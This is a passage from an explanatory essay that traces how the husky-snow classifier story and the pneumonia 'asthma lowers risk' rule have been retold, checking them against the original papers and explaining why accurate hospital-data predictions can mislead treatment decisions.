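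The published summary of a conference talk by Karol Przystalski lists the husky classifier among "famous failures", alongside Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to post abuse. The classifier is an odd choice because it behaved as its makers intended.

TAILOR's *Explainable AI*, a handbook entry from a research project on trustworthy AI, describes the experiment accurately. It mentions the 20 hand-selected photographs, the 60 further ones and the light background, and it explains that the choice of photographs was intentional. But it still places the deliberate use of snow among examples of accidental bias. It introduces the experiment as a famous example of "bias in, bias out", directly after a sentence about people inadvertently making wrong decisions because of bias in data collection, and follows it with COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend.

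Some writers cite the 2016 paper without repeating the story. The European Union's data-protection supervisor cites it as the source for LIME in guidance on managing AI risks (EDPS, 2025), and illustrates the method with a hypothetical network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Researchers who rerun the husky task are also less likely to forget that the bias was planted, because they need a biased set of photographs to start. Van Busschbach, for example, describes the classifier in the thesis abstract as trained on a biased dataset. Geng and colleagues likewise used the task in 2025 as a test with a known answer.

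These versions show which details tend to change in retelling, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot establish what share of all retellings correctly report that the flaw was planted.

| Date | Version | Model named | Planting mentioned | Snow behind | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The original paper | Logistic regression on network features | Yes | Wolves | Own experiment |
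| 2016 | Data Skeptic | Neural network | Yes | Not specified | Own paper |
| Undated | Singh | Neural network | Not in the slide text | Not in the slide text | Own paper |
| June 2017 | Nikolaychuk | Neural network | No | Wolves | The 2016 paper |
| August 2017 | UCI Applied Innovation | Classifier | No | Wolves | Singh's talk |
| October 2018 | Boozarjomehri | Classifier | No | A dog | The LIME research |
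| July 2019 | *LIME* | Classifier | No | Wolves | The 2016 paper |
| Undated | *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* | Neural network | Yes | Not specified | The 2016 paper |
| Undated | The Carpentries Incubator | Neural network | No | Wolves | Besse and colleagues, 2018 |
| Undated | Aveni | Model | No | Huskies | "A 2017 paper" |
| Current edition | *Introduction* | Classifier | No | Not specified | The 2016 paper |
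| Undated | TAILOR | Classifier | Yes | Wolves | The 2016 paper |

Apart from the original paper, none of these versions mentions logistic regression, including the ones that are right about the planting.

### How often scientific papers misquote their sources

Mistakes like these are common even in peer-reviewed journals. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature against their sources. A quotation here is any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong. About half of these, 8.0% of all quotations, were seriously wrong, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

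One early study in the field counted a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome as a serious error because the cited sources didn't mention the condition. A minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. By that standard, Aveni's wrong year is minor. Presenting the planted flaw as an accident is probably serious, because it contradicts a sentence in the paper. Many researchers also object to secondary quotations, which cite a source for something it took from another source, as the Carpentries lesson does with its husky pictures. Secondary quotations made up 5.3% in the studies that counted them.

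Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had estimated from 28 studies that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% seriously wrong (Jergas and Baethge 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The 2025 figure is lower because they changed the calculation. Many of the studies had reported how many references they checked but not how many quotations. An article often cites the same reference for several claims, so dividing errors by references makes the rate look too high. In the newer review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing quotation counts from studies that did report them, which averaged 1.56 quotations per reference. When they recalculated the 28 older studies this way, the total error rate fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement in accuracy over time.

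The adjustment may even make the rate too low. Studies that needed no adjustment had an average error rate of 21.5%, compared with 12.7% for those that did. Results also vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that the rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

Even a modest error rate adds up when writers copy from each other. If each writer relies only on the previous one and has an 8% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance that a story passes through five writers without one is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. About a third of such chains would therefore end in a seriously wrong version. In practice, some writers go back to the paper and correct what they have heard, as Branwen did.

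None of these rates applies directly to the husky story. Baethge and Jergas covered only medicine, and they excluded quotations on the web, where many of the husky retellings are. They also excluded studies that tracked how a single paper was quoted, because of the risk of selection bias. People are more likely to investigate how a paper is quoted when they already suspect that it has been misquoted, and the husky paper is such a case.

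### Whether the mistake matters

A teacher could reasonably answer that telling the demonstration as a discovery hardly matters. The logistic regression would have learned the same weights from the same 20 pictures if the wolves had been on snow by chance. Either way, the experiment illustrates what can happen when the background separates two classes perfectly, and the lesson is that developers should check their data for such patterns. That lesson is the same even in Aveni's version, which reverses the animals. Shortcuts also turn up in data without anyone planting them, so someone who hears the accidental version and concludes that such accidents happen is right.

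The mistake matters when people use the story as evidence of how often models learn shortcuts by themselves, because a planted flaw can't show that. For that purpose, Molnar's list has two examples instead of three. Branwen similarly complains that the tank legend exaggerates a real problem, and recommends replacing it with real examples of biased data. The husky story is a real example only of planted bias, though its proper citation makes it look like an ideal replacement.

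The accidental version also makes explanation methods seem more useful than they are. The researchers knew about the snow before they showed anyone an explanation, but in Aveni's telling the tools reveal a flaw that nobody had suspected. Explanations helped much less in Adebayo and colleagues' study, where the participants didn't know what to look for. EDPS advises EU institutions to consider techniques such as LIME, and one of the reasons it gives for wanting explanations is that people can then readily identify a model's errors and biases. An official who knows only the accidental version would expect too much from that advice.

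A speaker can correct the story by adding that the researchers chose the photographs so that only the wolves had snow behind them. A speaker who wants an example of an accidental shortcut can find one in the same research. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the name of one frequent poster, Keith, appeared in 12% of the messages from the atheism discussion group, while nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group. The name was therefore a perfect sign of atheism within that collection, but it would be useless anywhere else. Singh's slides also include this example, illustrated with a message from "Keith Richards" on the subject "Christianity is the answer".

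## The asthma rule: a pattern read in one model and inferred in another

The asthma pattern occurred naturally in American hospital records that doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh began using in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Surprisingly, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The researchers read this pattern in the output of a program that generates if-then rules, and inferred that their neural network had learned it too. Every patient in the records already had pneumonia, so no model could have learned from them that asthma protects people against getting it, contrary to the popular story.

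### The Pittsburgh project

In the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable.

The data, described in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), came from a commercial database of patients who left 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. The researchers selected 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died in hospital, and randomly assigned 9,847 to training and the other 4,352 to testing. Clinical experts picked 46 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The database used the same code for a normal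 finding and for one missing from the medical record, so "no asthma" could also mean that nobody had recorded whether the patient had asthma.

The project was about home treatment, but all of these patients were in hospital. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained on such data learns who survives with hospital care. To use it to decide whom to send home, they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would be equally safe at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption and noted that the ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home at random, which would be unethical.

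The 1997 paper compared eight models, including a neural network, a logistic regression and the rule learner. For each model, it took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many had died. The eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other for every group size from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, but the rates were so low that one point was a large difference. Over repeated random splits of the data, 0.9% of the safest 30% died when the neural network ranked the patients, against 1.5% for a method that looks up the most similar past patients. Most of the other differences were too small to establish with 4,352 test patients. Cooper and colleagues calculated that telling logistic regression apart from competing models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in one comparison more than two million.

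### How the rule learner worked

The rule learner consisted of two programs. The first, RL, searched the training data for rules that predict whether a patient is at low or high risk. One rule that Ambrosino and colleagues print predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Another predicts high risk if the systolic blood pressure is under 60. RL started with general rules and made them more specific. It kept a rule if it was strong enough on the training patients and covered at least one patient that earlier rules had missed. For the 1997 comparison, the team ran RL with four strength thresholds and pooled the results, which gave 738 rules.

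The second program, Optimizer, chose which of these to use. Accuracy was a poor guide for this, because a program that called everybody low risk would be right 89% of the time and no help to any doctor. The researchers therefore put a price on each kind of error:

cost = *c* × (patients called low risk who died) + (patients called high risk who survived)

Optimizer put the strongest rule at the top of a list, gave more weight to the patients that rule got wrong, and repeated the process to add more rules. It then tested the list at each length, starting with no rules, and kept the version with the lowest cost on the training patients. When rules disagreed about a patient, it added up the strengths of the rules on each side and went with the stronger side. If no rule applied, it classified the patient as high risk.

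The choice of *c* made an enormous difference on the 4,352 test patients:

| *c* | Called low risk | Of these, died | Survivors called high risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) | 18 | 89.9% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) | 2,395 | 44.6% |

The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk, so the version with half the accuracy was the useful one. When *c* is 30, that version's penalty is 30 × 15 + 2,395 = 2,845, while the more accurate version's is 30 × 422 + 18 = 12,678.

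A person could read each of these rules, but reading a whole model took some patience because the final versions in 1997 contained between 90 and 427 of them. Because the rules were combined by voting, a rule linking asthma to low risk would be one vote among several, and a patient with asthma and dangerously low blood pressure could still be rated high risk.

### Where the asthma rule is documented

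The rule appears in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, an August 2015 conference paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana had helped train the project's neural networks as a graduate student and was by then at Microsoft Research. The paper reports that "on one of the pneumonia datasets" the rule-based system learned "HasAsthama(x) [sic] ⇒ LowerRisk(x)". It cites Ambrosino and colleagues for rule-based learning in general.

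The cited paper does not contain the asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues mention asthma once, in a list of the variables they gave the program, and the only rules they print are about young patients and low blood pressure. They say they purposely did not dwell on the results because their paper was about the method. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues printed the same two examples and mentioned asthma only as a variable. *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, by Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, describes neural networks that they trained on the same database in 1995, and doesn't mention asthma.

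The project also had a second dataset of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Canada. It included people treated at home, and 1,601 of its patients formed the training set. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) lists the 22 variables that appeared in the rules learned from this dataset. Asthma is not among them, although it was one of the variables the rule learner could use.

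The written evidence for the rule comes from one of the participants, about twenty years later. That is no reason to doubt that the rule existed. A journal would not have printed all 738 rules, and the final versions used 41 of the 46 variables on average, so it would be odd if asthma had never appeared in one. Anyone with the data could also look for the pattern again, as Caruana did. But the papers don't report how strong the rule was, how many patients it covered or whether Optimizer kept it. The wording is probably a paraphrase too, because the printed rules assign patients to "low risk" or "high risk" and don't compare them with an average.

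The 2015 paper doesn't name the dataset either. The 14,199 hospital patients are the more likely source, because the published rules from the smaller dataset did not use asthma and the 2015 paper found "the same pattern" in the larger one.

In a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) says that the program came up with the asthma rule one night and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma got to care sooner and received more aggressive treatment.

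### Did the neural network learn it too?

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues wrote that because the pattern had turned up in the rules, "certainly the neural nets had learned it" as well. Two years later, Caruana was "pretty sure" of this. Neither text describes anyone finding the pattern in a network, and according to the 2017 abstract, the team did not know what the network had learned.

They could have tested this without looking inside the model, by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Another variable counts how many of ten diseases, including asthma, the patient has, so the test would also have to raise that count by one. None of the project's papers reports such a test.

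The researchers' argument about the neural network relied on the other models. The rule learner's output supports that argument less than it seems to, because a rule can be true of a group for reasons unrelated to the condition it names. In a hypothetical example, half of all pneumonia patients are under 50 and 4% of them die, while 18% of the older half die, so the average is 11%. Of the 200 patients with asthma, 150 are under 50, and asthma makes no difference to anybody's risk. Six of the younger asthma patients and nine of the older ones die, which is 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. A program could correctly report that patients with asthma die less often than average, but a neural network given everyone's age as well would predict no better by using asthma and might ignore it.

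The project's logistic regression is better evidence. The 2015 paper mentions that it also gave asthma a negative weight, meaning that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A regression estimates each weight while accounting for the other variables in the model, so age alone is less likely to explain the result. Asthma would have been just as useful for prediction in a neural network trained on the same variables, and the network in the 1997 comparison received all 46 variables.

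However, a model can do well on these data without using most of the variables. The models in the 1997 comparison used from 6 to 46 variables, yet their error rates were within a percentage point of each other. The network's accuracy therefore can't show that it relied on any particular variable.

It also isn't clear which network "the neural net" was. The network in the 1997 paper had 63 inputs (the 46 variables, 17 of them in two forms), eight hidden units and one output. The 2015 paper describes the most accurate models as multitask networks, which learn to predict several related things at once. The multitask network that Caruana and colleagues described in 1995 used only 30 measurements as inputs and learned to predict later laboratory results as well as the risk of death. The inputs they name include age, sex and pulse, but not asthma.

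The network in the 2005 paper did have asthma among its 196 inputs, but the other models trained on that dataset don't support the inference that it learned the asthma pattern. Neither the rules nor the logistic regression used asthma, although the regression used 102 variables. The 1,601 training patients may have been too few to reveal the pattern, or the models may have missed it because they were predicting a different outcome. They predicted any "dire outcome", which included admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as well as death, so good treatment would have done less to hide how ill a patient had been.

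"Pretty sure" seems about right for a network that received asthma as an input and was trained on the 14,199 hospital patients, while "certainly" seems too strong. Nobody has shown how much asthma affected its predictions.

### Why the team set the network aside

Caruana and colleagues could have repaired the asthma pattern in the network by retraining it without the patients who had asthma, removing asthma from the inputs, or marking all those patients as deaths in the training data. But they worried that the network might contain other dangerous patterns that the rule learner had not revealed. In their hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive especially aggressive treatment, so a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

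According to the 2015 paper, the team had hoped to run a clinical trial, and the networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. But the team decided to go forward only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, where anyone who disagreed with the weight on asthma could change it by hand. By Caruana's account, then, no patient with asthma was ever sent home because of the network's prediction.

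The older papers partly support this history. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues called the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness, because it is hard to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, fits the history less well. It presents a neural network as the best of 11 models and estimates that following the network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments. It lists asthma as a variable but doesn't mention the asthma pattern or any decision that networks were too risky.

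The two accounts don't contradict each other, since the 2005 study only applied the network to old records and called its estimates preliminary. But the asthma problem is relevant to those estimates. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of the 394 had a dire outcome. Of the 394, 132 had actually been in hospital, and the paper assumes that they would have done as well at home.

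### How much accuracy was at stake

The 2015 paper describes the network's advantage using AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the other, the gap was about 0.02. People who quote the first pair of numbers next to the asthma rule are probably combining two datasets:

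| | Hospital patients only | Hospital and home patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199 | 2,287 |
| Test patients | 4,352 | 686 |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death, severe complications or certain intensive-care admissions |
| Neural network | About 0.02 above logistic regression | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | No AUC given | 0.851 |

The larger gap, the famous 0.86 against 0.77, also exaggerates how much accuracy the team gave up by rejecting the network. Cooper and colleagues trained each model on growing numbers of patients. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 patients but 0.774 with all 1,601, a drop they suspect was related to how they chose its variables. With 1,200 patients, the network scored 0.866, so its lead was less than half the famous one. On the full data, the rule learner, which people could read, scored only 0.012 below the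 network, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Finding the pattern again in 2015

The purpose of the 2015 paper was to show that nobody had to make this trade. Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of interpretable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It predicts the probability of death *p* from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

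The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a function of one variable, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a function of two, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every *f*ⱼ is a straight line and there are no *f*ᵢⱼ terms. In a GA2M, each function can take whatever shape fits the data, and people can still read the model because each *f*ⱼ can be drawn as a graph and each *f*ᵢⱼ as a coloured map.

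The training procedure first fits the single-variable functions, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each would help explain what remains. The pneumonia model kept 10 pairs alongside the 46 single variables, for a total of 56 terms. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.854 without the pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and are much harder to read, reached 0.846. The paper's results table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana wrote in 2017 that the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

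The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the rule had. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier care and more of it, and proposed to investigate before removing or editing the terms. In the 2017 abstract, Caruana instead gives the two new conditions as chest pain and heart disease, and adds that the old network probably learned these patterns too. These discoveries support the decision to distrust the network because they show that the data contained other patterns of the kind the team had feared, but the evidence that the network used them is as indirect as it is for asthma.

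The graphs also revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate graph had a strange shape, so the researchers checked and found no patient with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. The database had coded everyone in that range as normal, along with the patients whose heart rate nobody had measured.

Editing a term is simple arithmetic. A patient with an average risk of 10% has a score of about −2.2. According to the paper, being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the score to −1.85 and the risk to 13.6%. Suppose the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure, since the paper shows this term as a graph). The score falls to −2.15 and the risk to 10.4%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the risk returns to 13.6%. If the doctor makes it add 0.3 instead, the risk rises to 17.5%. The other 55 terms stay the same. Each term is centred on zero across the training patients, so deleting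 one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

The graph for asthma alone overstates how much asthma lowers the predicted risk for a patient who has no other disease besides pneumonia. The GA2M also has a term for the number of diseases, and asthma counts towards it. Having no disease besides pneumonia lowers the predicted risk, so a patient who also has asthma loses that reduction while gaining the one for asthma. The effect of asthma on the prediction is the sum of these two changes.

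Caruana's advice on repairs also changed. The 2015 paper lists removing the asthma variable as one way to fix a network. The 2017 abstract warns that removing such variables from the data doesn't solve the problem, and recommends keeping them in a model that people can read and edit. The later advice makes more sense, because a model trained without the asthma variable could use others in the pneumonia data, such as wheezing, as a partial substitute, and that would be harder to spot.

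### How the accounts changed

| Year | Account | Asthma pattern | Statement about neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Ambrosino and colleagues | Not mentioned | One of several methods under study |
| 1995 | Caruana and colleagues | Not mentioned | New training methods reduce errors |
| 1997 | Cooper and colleagues | Not mentioned | Hard to inspect or modify |
| 2005 | Cooper and colleagues | Not mentioned | Best of 11 models |
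| 2015 | Caruana and colleagues | Seen in the rules, the regression and the GA2M | "Certainly" learned it |
| 2017 | Caruana | Seen in the rules and the newer model | "Pretty sure" it learned it |
| 2024 | North Carolina Medical Journal | Seen in "other similar models" | Not singled out |

The 2015 and 2017 accounts distinguish the rule learner from the neural network, but the distinction is easy to lose. In July 2024 the North Carolina Medical Journal published *Opening the "Black Box"*, an interview with Caruana. Its introduction doesn't mention rules and attributes the asthma result to "other similar models" and the explanation to previous research, as if Caruana had known about both before starting work. In the 2017 version, the rule came from a program that colleagues were training on the same data, and it surprised everyone. A reader who assumes that the "similar models" were neural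 networks will come away with the popular story, even though the journal didn't state it.

Caruana's own claims had also become broader by then. In the interview he says that every model anyone has ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are "wrong", by which he means true in the data but unsuitable for the model's purpose. His warning deserves attention because he has read many such models, but a claim about every model goes far beyond the pneumonia evidence. One of the eight models in the 1997 comparison used only six variables, so it is unlikely to have learned that many wrong things.

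## Why the asthma pattern was true and still unsafe to act on

The pneumonia models that linked asthma to lower risk probably reflected the hospital records accurately. The danger was that the Pittsburgh team planned to use the models' predictions, which were based on deaths in hospital, to identify patients who could safely stay out of hospital.

### Two different probabilities

Let *x* stand for everything a doctor knows about a patient on arrival, such as age, blood pressure and asthma. A model trained on hospital patients estimates

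P(death | *x*, usual hospital care)

The vertical bar means "given", so this is the share of patients like this one who die when doctors treat them as they normally do. To decide whom to send home, a doctor needs a different number:

P(death | *x*, do(home))

The "do" means somebody sends the patient home regardless of what doctors would normally choose. The resulting risk of death also differs from the death rate among patients who actually went home, because doctors mostly send home people who look well.

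The first probability is a poor guide to the second whenever the usual care is what keeps a group of patients alive.

### A perfect model that costs lives

In an invented example, 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with pneumonia, and 100 of them have asthma. The hospital treats everyone with asthma intensively, and 5% of them die, compared with 11% of the other 900. If the patients with asthma stayed at home, 20% of them would die.

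| | Patients | Deaths if all are in hospital | Deaths if those with asthma stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| No asthma | 900 | 99 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 104 | 119 |

A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma, and which is perfectly accurate about both groups, predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. If the hospital has to free 100 beds and sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it sends home everyone with asthma, and 15 more people die.

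Suppose that 12% of the other patients would die at home. Sending 100 of them home instead would cause about one extra death. The hospital should therefore compare how much each group's risk rises at home, which is 15 percentage points for the asthma patients and 1 for the others. Neither figure can be calculated from records of hospital patients alone, and more of those records would only give better estimates of the 5% and 11% death rates in hospital.

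### The assumption the team wrote down in 1995

Ambrosino and colleagues in Pittsburgh originally wanted a program that would answer "admit" or "outpatient therapy", but they renamed the answers "high risk" and "low risk" because their data covered only hospital patients. Even their definition of survival depended on the hospital stay, since they counted patients as alive if they were discharged alive or stayed more than 60 days.

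In the notation above, their assumption about home treatment means that when P(death | *x*, usual hospital care) is very low, P(death | *x*, do(home)) is no higher. They also assumed that low-risk patients would do well in other ways, such as losing their symptoms and returning to normal activities. Asthma is a plausible exception to the first assumption, although they didn't mention it as one.

They planned to check both assumptions on a second set of patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. This check is better than none, but it could easily give false reassurance. If doctors sent home only asthma patients with very mild pneumonia, few of those patients would die, and the assumption would seem to hold for everyone with asthma.

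### Whether asthma was a shortcut at all

Asthma only partly fits the definition of a shortcut. It predicted the label, as snow did for the wolves. But snow was irrelevant to the task, whereas medical experts chose asthma as one of the variables because they considered it important, though they expected it to raise the risk rather than lower it.

The bigger difference is that the snow rule fails on photographs from somewhere else, while the asthma pattern should hold in any hospital that treats these patients in a similar way, so an external test would not expose it. In *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) compared 2,700 people with asthma admitted to Swiss hospitals for pneumonia between 2002 and 2010 with patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. Of those with asthma, 1.4% died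 in hospital, against 4.8% of the others. There was a smaller difference in the same direction for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (5.8% against 6.7%), similar to the pattern for chronic lung disease that Caruana and colleagues found in the old American data. Testing the Pittsburgh models in Switzerland would probably have made the asthma rule look better.

Using a model to decide on treatment changes the conditions its predictions depend on, so it is more accurate to say that the models correctly predicted the wrong quantity than that they took a shortcut. It is also slightly wrong to blame a confounder if treatment explains the pattern. In that case, asthma would have reduced deaths, but only by leading doctors to give patients better care. The hospital name on an X-ray, by contrast, predicts disease without affecting it.

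Caruana made a similar point in the 2017 abstract by imagining two users. An insurer setting prices and reserving money for future care should use a model that counts asthma as lowering the risk of death, because its forecasts will be more accurate, but someone deciding which patients to admit should not. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues had written that models "incorrectly learn" that asthma lowers risk. The later view, that a model is right or wrong only for a particular use, is better. Even the insurer's forecasts depend on hospitals continuing to treat patients with asthma as they do now.

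### Why fewer patients with asthma died

The usual explanation for the pattern is intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state as a fact that patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went directly to an intensive care unit. In the 2017 abstract, the doctors on the project said only that such patients probably sought help sooner and were admitted at once, "or possibly even to the ICU". Neither text reports how many patients went to intensive care, and none of the 46 variables in the models recorded whether a patient did.

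How dangerous it would be to send these patients home depends on what explains the pattern. If hospital treatment protects them, they would lose that protection at home. If they benefit from the steroids that many people with asthma inhale every day, they would keep that benefit at home. If the pattern comes from faulty records, asthma isn't protective, and these patients might be about as safe at home as other equally ill patients.

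Researchers have since studied related questions in other patients. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2013), in *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, reviewed the records of 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 flu pandemic. Only about 17% had pneumonia. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients in Spain, 139 of whom had asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* looked at people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

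| Study | Outcome | Patients with asthma compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Dusemund and colleagues | Death in hospital | 1.4% against 4.8%, matched on age, sex and month |
| Myles and colleagues | Death, or intensive or high-dependency care | 11.2% against 19.8%; adjusted odds ratio 0.62 (0.36 to 1.05) |
| Terraneo and colleagues | Death | Similar |
| *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* | Death within 28 days | Stable asthma: adjusted hazard ratio 0.65 (0.44 to 0.97) |

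A ratio below 1 means patients with asthma did better, and the range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. The Spanish result doesn't really contradict the others. If 5% of patients die, a group of 139 would have about seven deaths, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Age can't be the main explanation for the asthma pattern, although people with asthma are often younger. In Spain they were nine years younger on average, and their pneumonia was less severe. But the Swiss researchers compared people of the same age, and adjusting for age in the British study only changed the odds ratio from 0.51 to 0.49. The Pittsburgh regression and the newer additive model also included age.

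Doctors may admit people with asthma more readily, in which case those in hospital would be less sick to begin with. The British figures suggest otherwise, since patients with asthma needed oxygen on arrival more often than the others (36.4% against 26%) and were about equally likely to have pneumonia. The Swiss database had no measure of pneumonia severity, so milder illness could explain some of the difference there.

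The evidence is mixed for the standard explanation, that patients with asthma died less often because they received more intensive care. *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* supports it, because patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than others, needed invasive ventilation about as often, and died less often. In the British study, however, patients with asthma were less likely to end up in intensive care or die. That study counted intensive care as a bad outcome, so a hospital that sent everyone with asthma there as a precaution would have looked worse. The sepsis patients were all critically ill, so a difference in who reached intensive care is unlikely to explain why those with stable asthma died less often. Patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, so asthma itself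 clearly does not protect patients.

Myles and colleagues found that 66% of patients with asthma reached hospital within four days of falling ill, against 53% of the others. They concluded that early admission and inhaled steroids explained most of the advantage. "Most" seems generous, because adjusting for both moved the odds ratio from 0.51 to 0.73, only a little over half of the way to 1 on the logarithmic scale used for such ratios. The time of admission was also missing for 29% of patients.

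Dusemund and colleagues tried to test whether close medical attention helps by looking at people with heart failure, whom doctors also watch carefully. These patients died more often than their matched controls (12.5% against 9.4%). The researchers took this as indirect evidence against early attention as the explanation, but heart failure is itself dangerous enough to hide a benefit from seeing a doctor early.

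Among patients with asthma in Britain, 7.4% of those who used inhaled steroids died or needed intensive or high-dependency care, compared with 15.4% of those who didn't. In Spain, inhaled steroids made no difference. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* points out that in the British study the steroids helped only people with asthma, which suggests that they don't protect against flu by themselves.

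The case for steroids given in hospital is stronger. In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, 61% of American patients with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of those without asthma. According to *ARDS and corticosteroids*, a review, steroids reduce hospital deaths from severe pneumonia by about 38%, and in one trial hydrocortisone cut the death rate from 12% to 6%. Doctors who gave steroids for an asthma attack may therefore have unintentionally treated the pneumonia too. This would explain only part of the pattern, because the review reports no such benefit in less severe pneumonia.

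Hospital staff may not code asthma when a dying patient has more urgent problems. Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and 100 of them die, the same rate as for other pneumonia patients. If staff code asthma for 80% of the survivors but only 40% of those who die, the records show 760 patients with asthma and 40 deaths, or 5.3%. Asthma would appear to cut the risk of death by about half, even though it had no effect.

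This happens with other diseases. *Effect of the Diagnosis of Inflammatory Bowel Disease on Risk-Adjusted Mortality* cites earlier work by Jencks and colleagues in which patients with a recorded diagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure, angina or ischaemic heart disease were more likely to survive, which Jencks and colleagues attributed to under-reporting. Angina and ischaemic heart disease are close to the chest pain and heart disease that Caruana lists alongside asthma, so for those conditions too, under-reporting is a possible alternative to the 2017 abstract's explanation of faster and better care.

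Missed asthma cases are a more serious worry for the Swiss study, which relied on diagnosis codes, than for the Pittsburgh data, which came partly from a standardised review of medical charts. *A comparison of comorbidities obtained from hospital administrative data and medical charts* found that codes miss many chronic conditions that the charts mention. But the Pittsburgh data also treated a missing entry as "no asthma", so they could still miss cases.

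Different hospital treatment, including steroids, looks like the best-supported explanation, and it's close to what the Pittsburgh doctors guessed. The claim that asthma patients were admitted directly to intensive care has weaker support, and people who retell the story should present it as a guess.

None of these studies measured what happens to people with asthma and pneumonia who stay at home. Caruana and colleagues write that their risk is "much higher" without hospital care, but give no figure or source. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a national cohort study, found that people with asthma but no COPD were about 1.5 times as likely as others to die of respiratory disease, though no more likely to die overall. That study covered the general population, so it gives only a hint of the risk for pneumonia patients at home. Not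 knowing that risk was a good enough reason for the team not to send patients with asthma home based on their low risk in hospital.

### Accurate models that mislead once doctors use them

The asthma problem is one case of a more general problem that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) studied in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They worked out mathematically when a model that guides treatment will harm patients, and whether its accuracy afterwards will reveal the harm. They assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the new model divides patients into two groups and recommends treatment for only one. They show that good accuracy on old data, even in an external test, doesn't guarantee that using the model will help.

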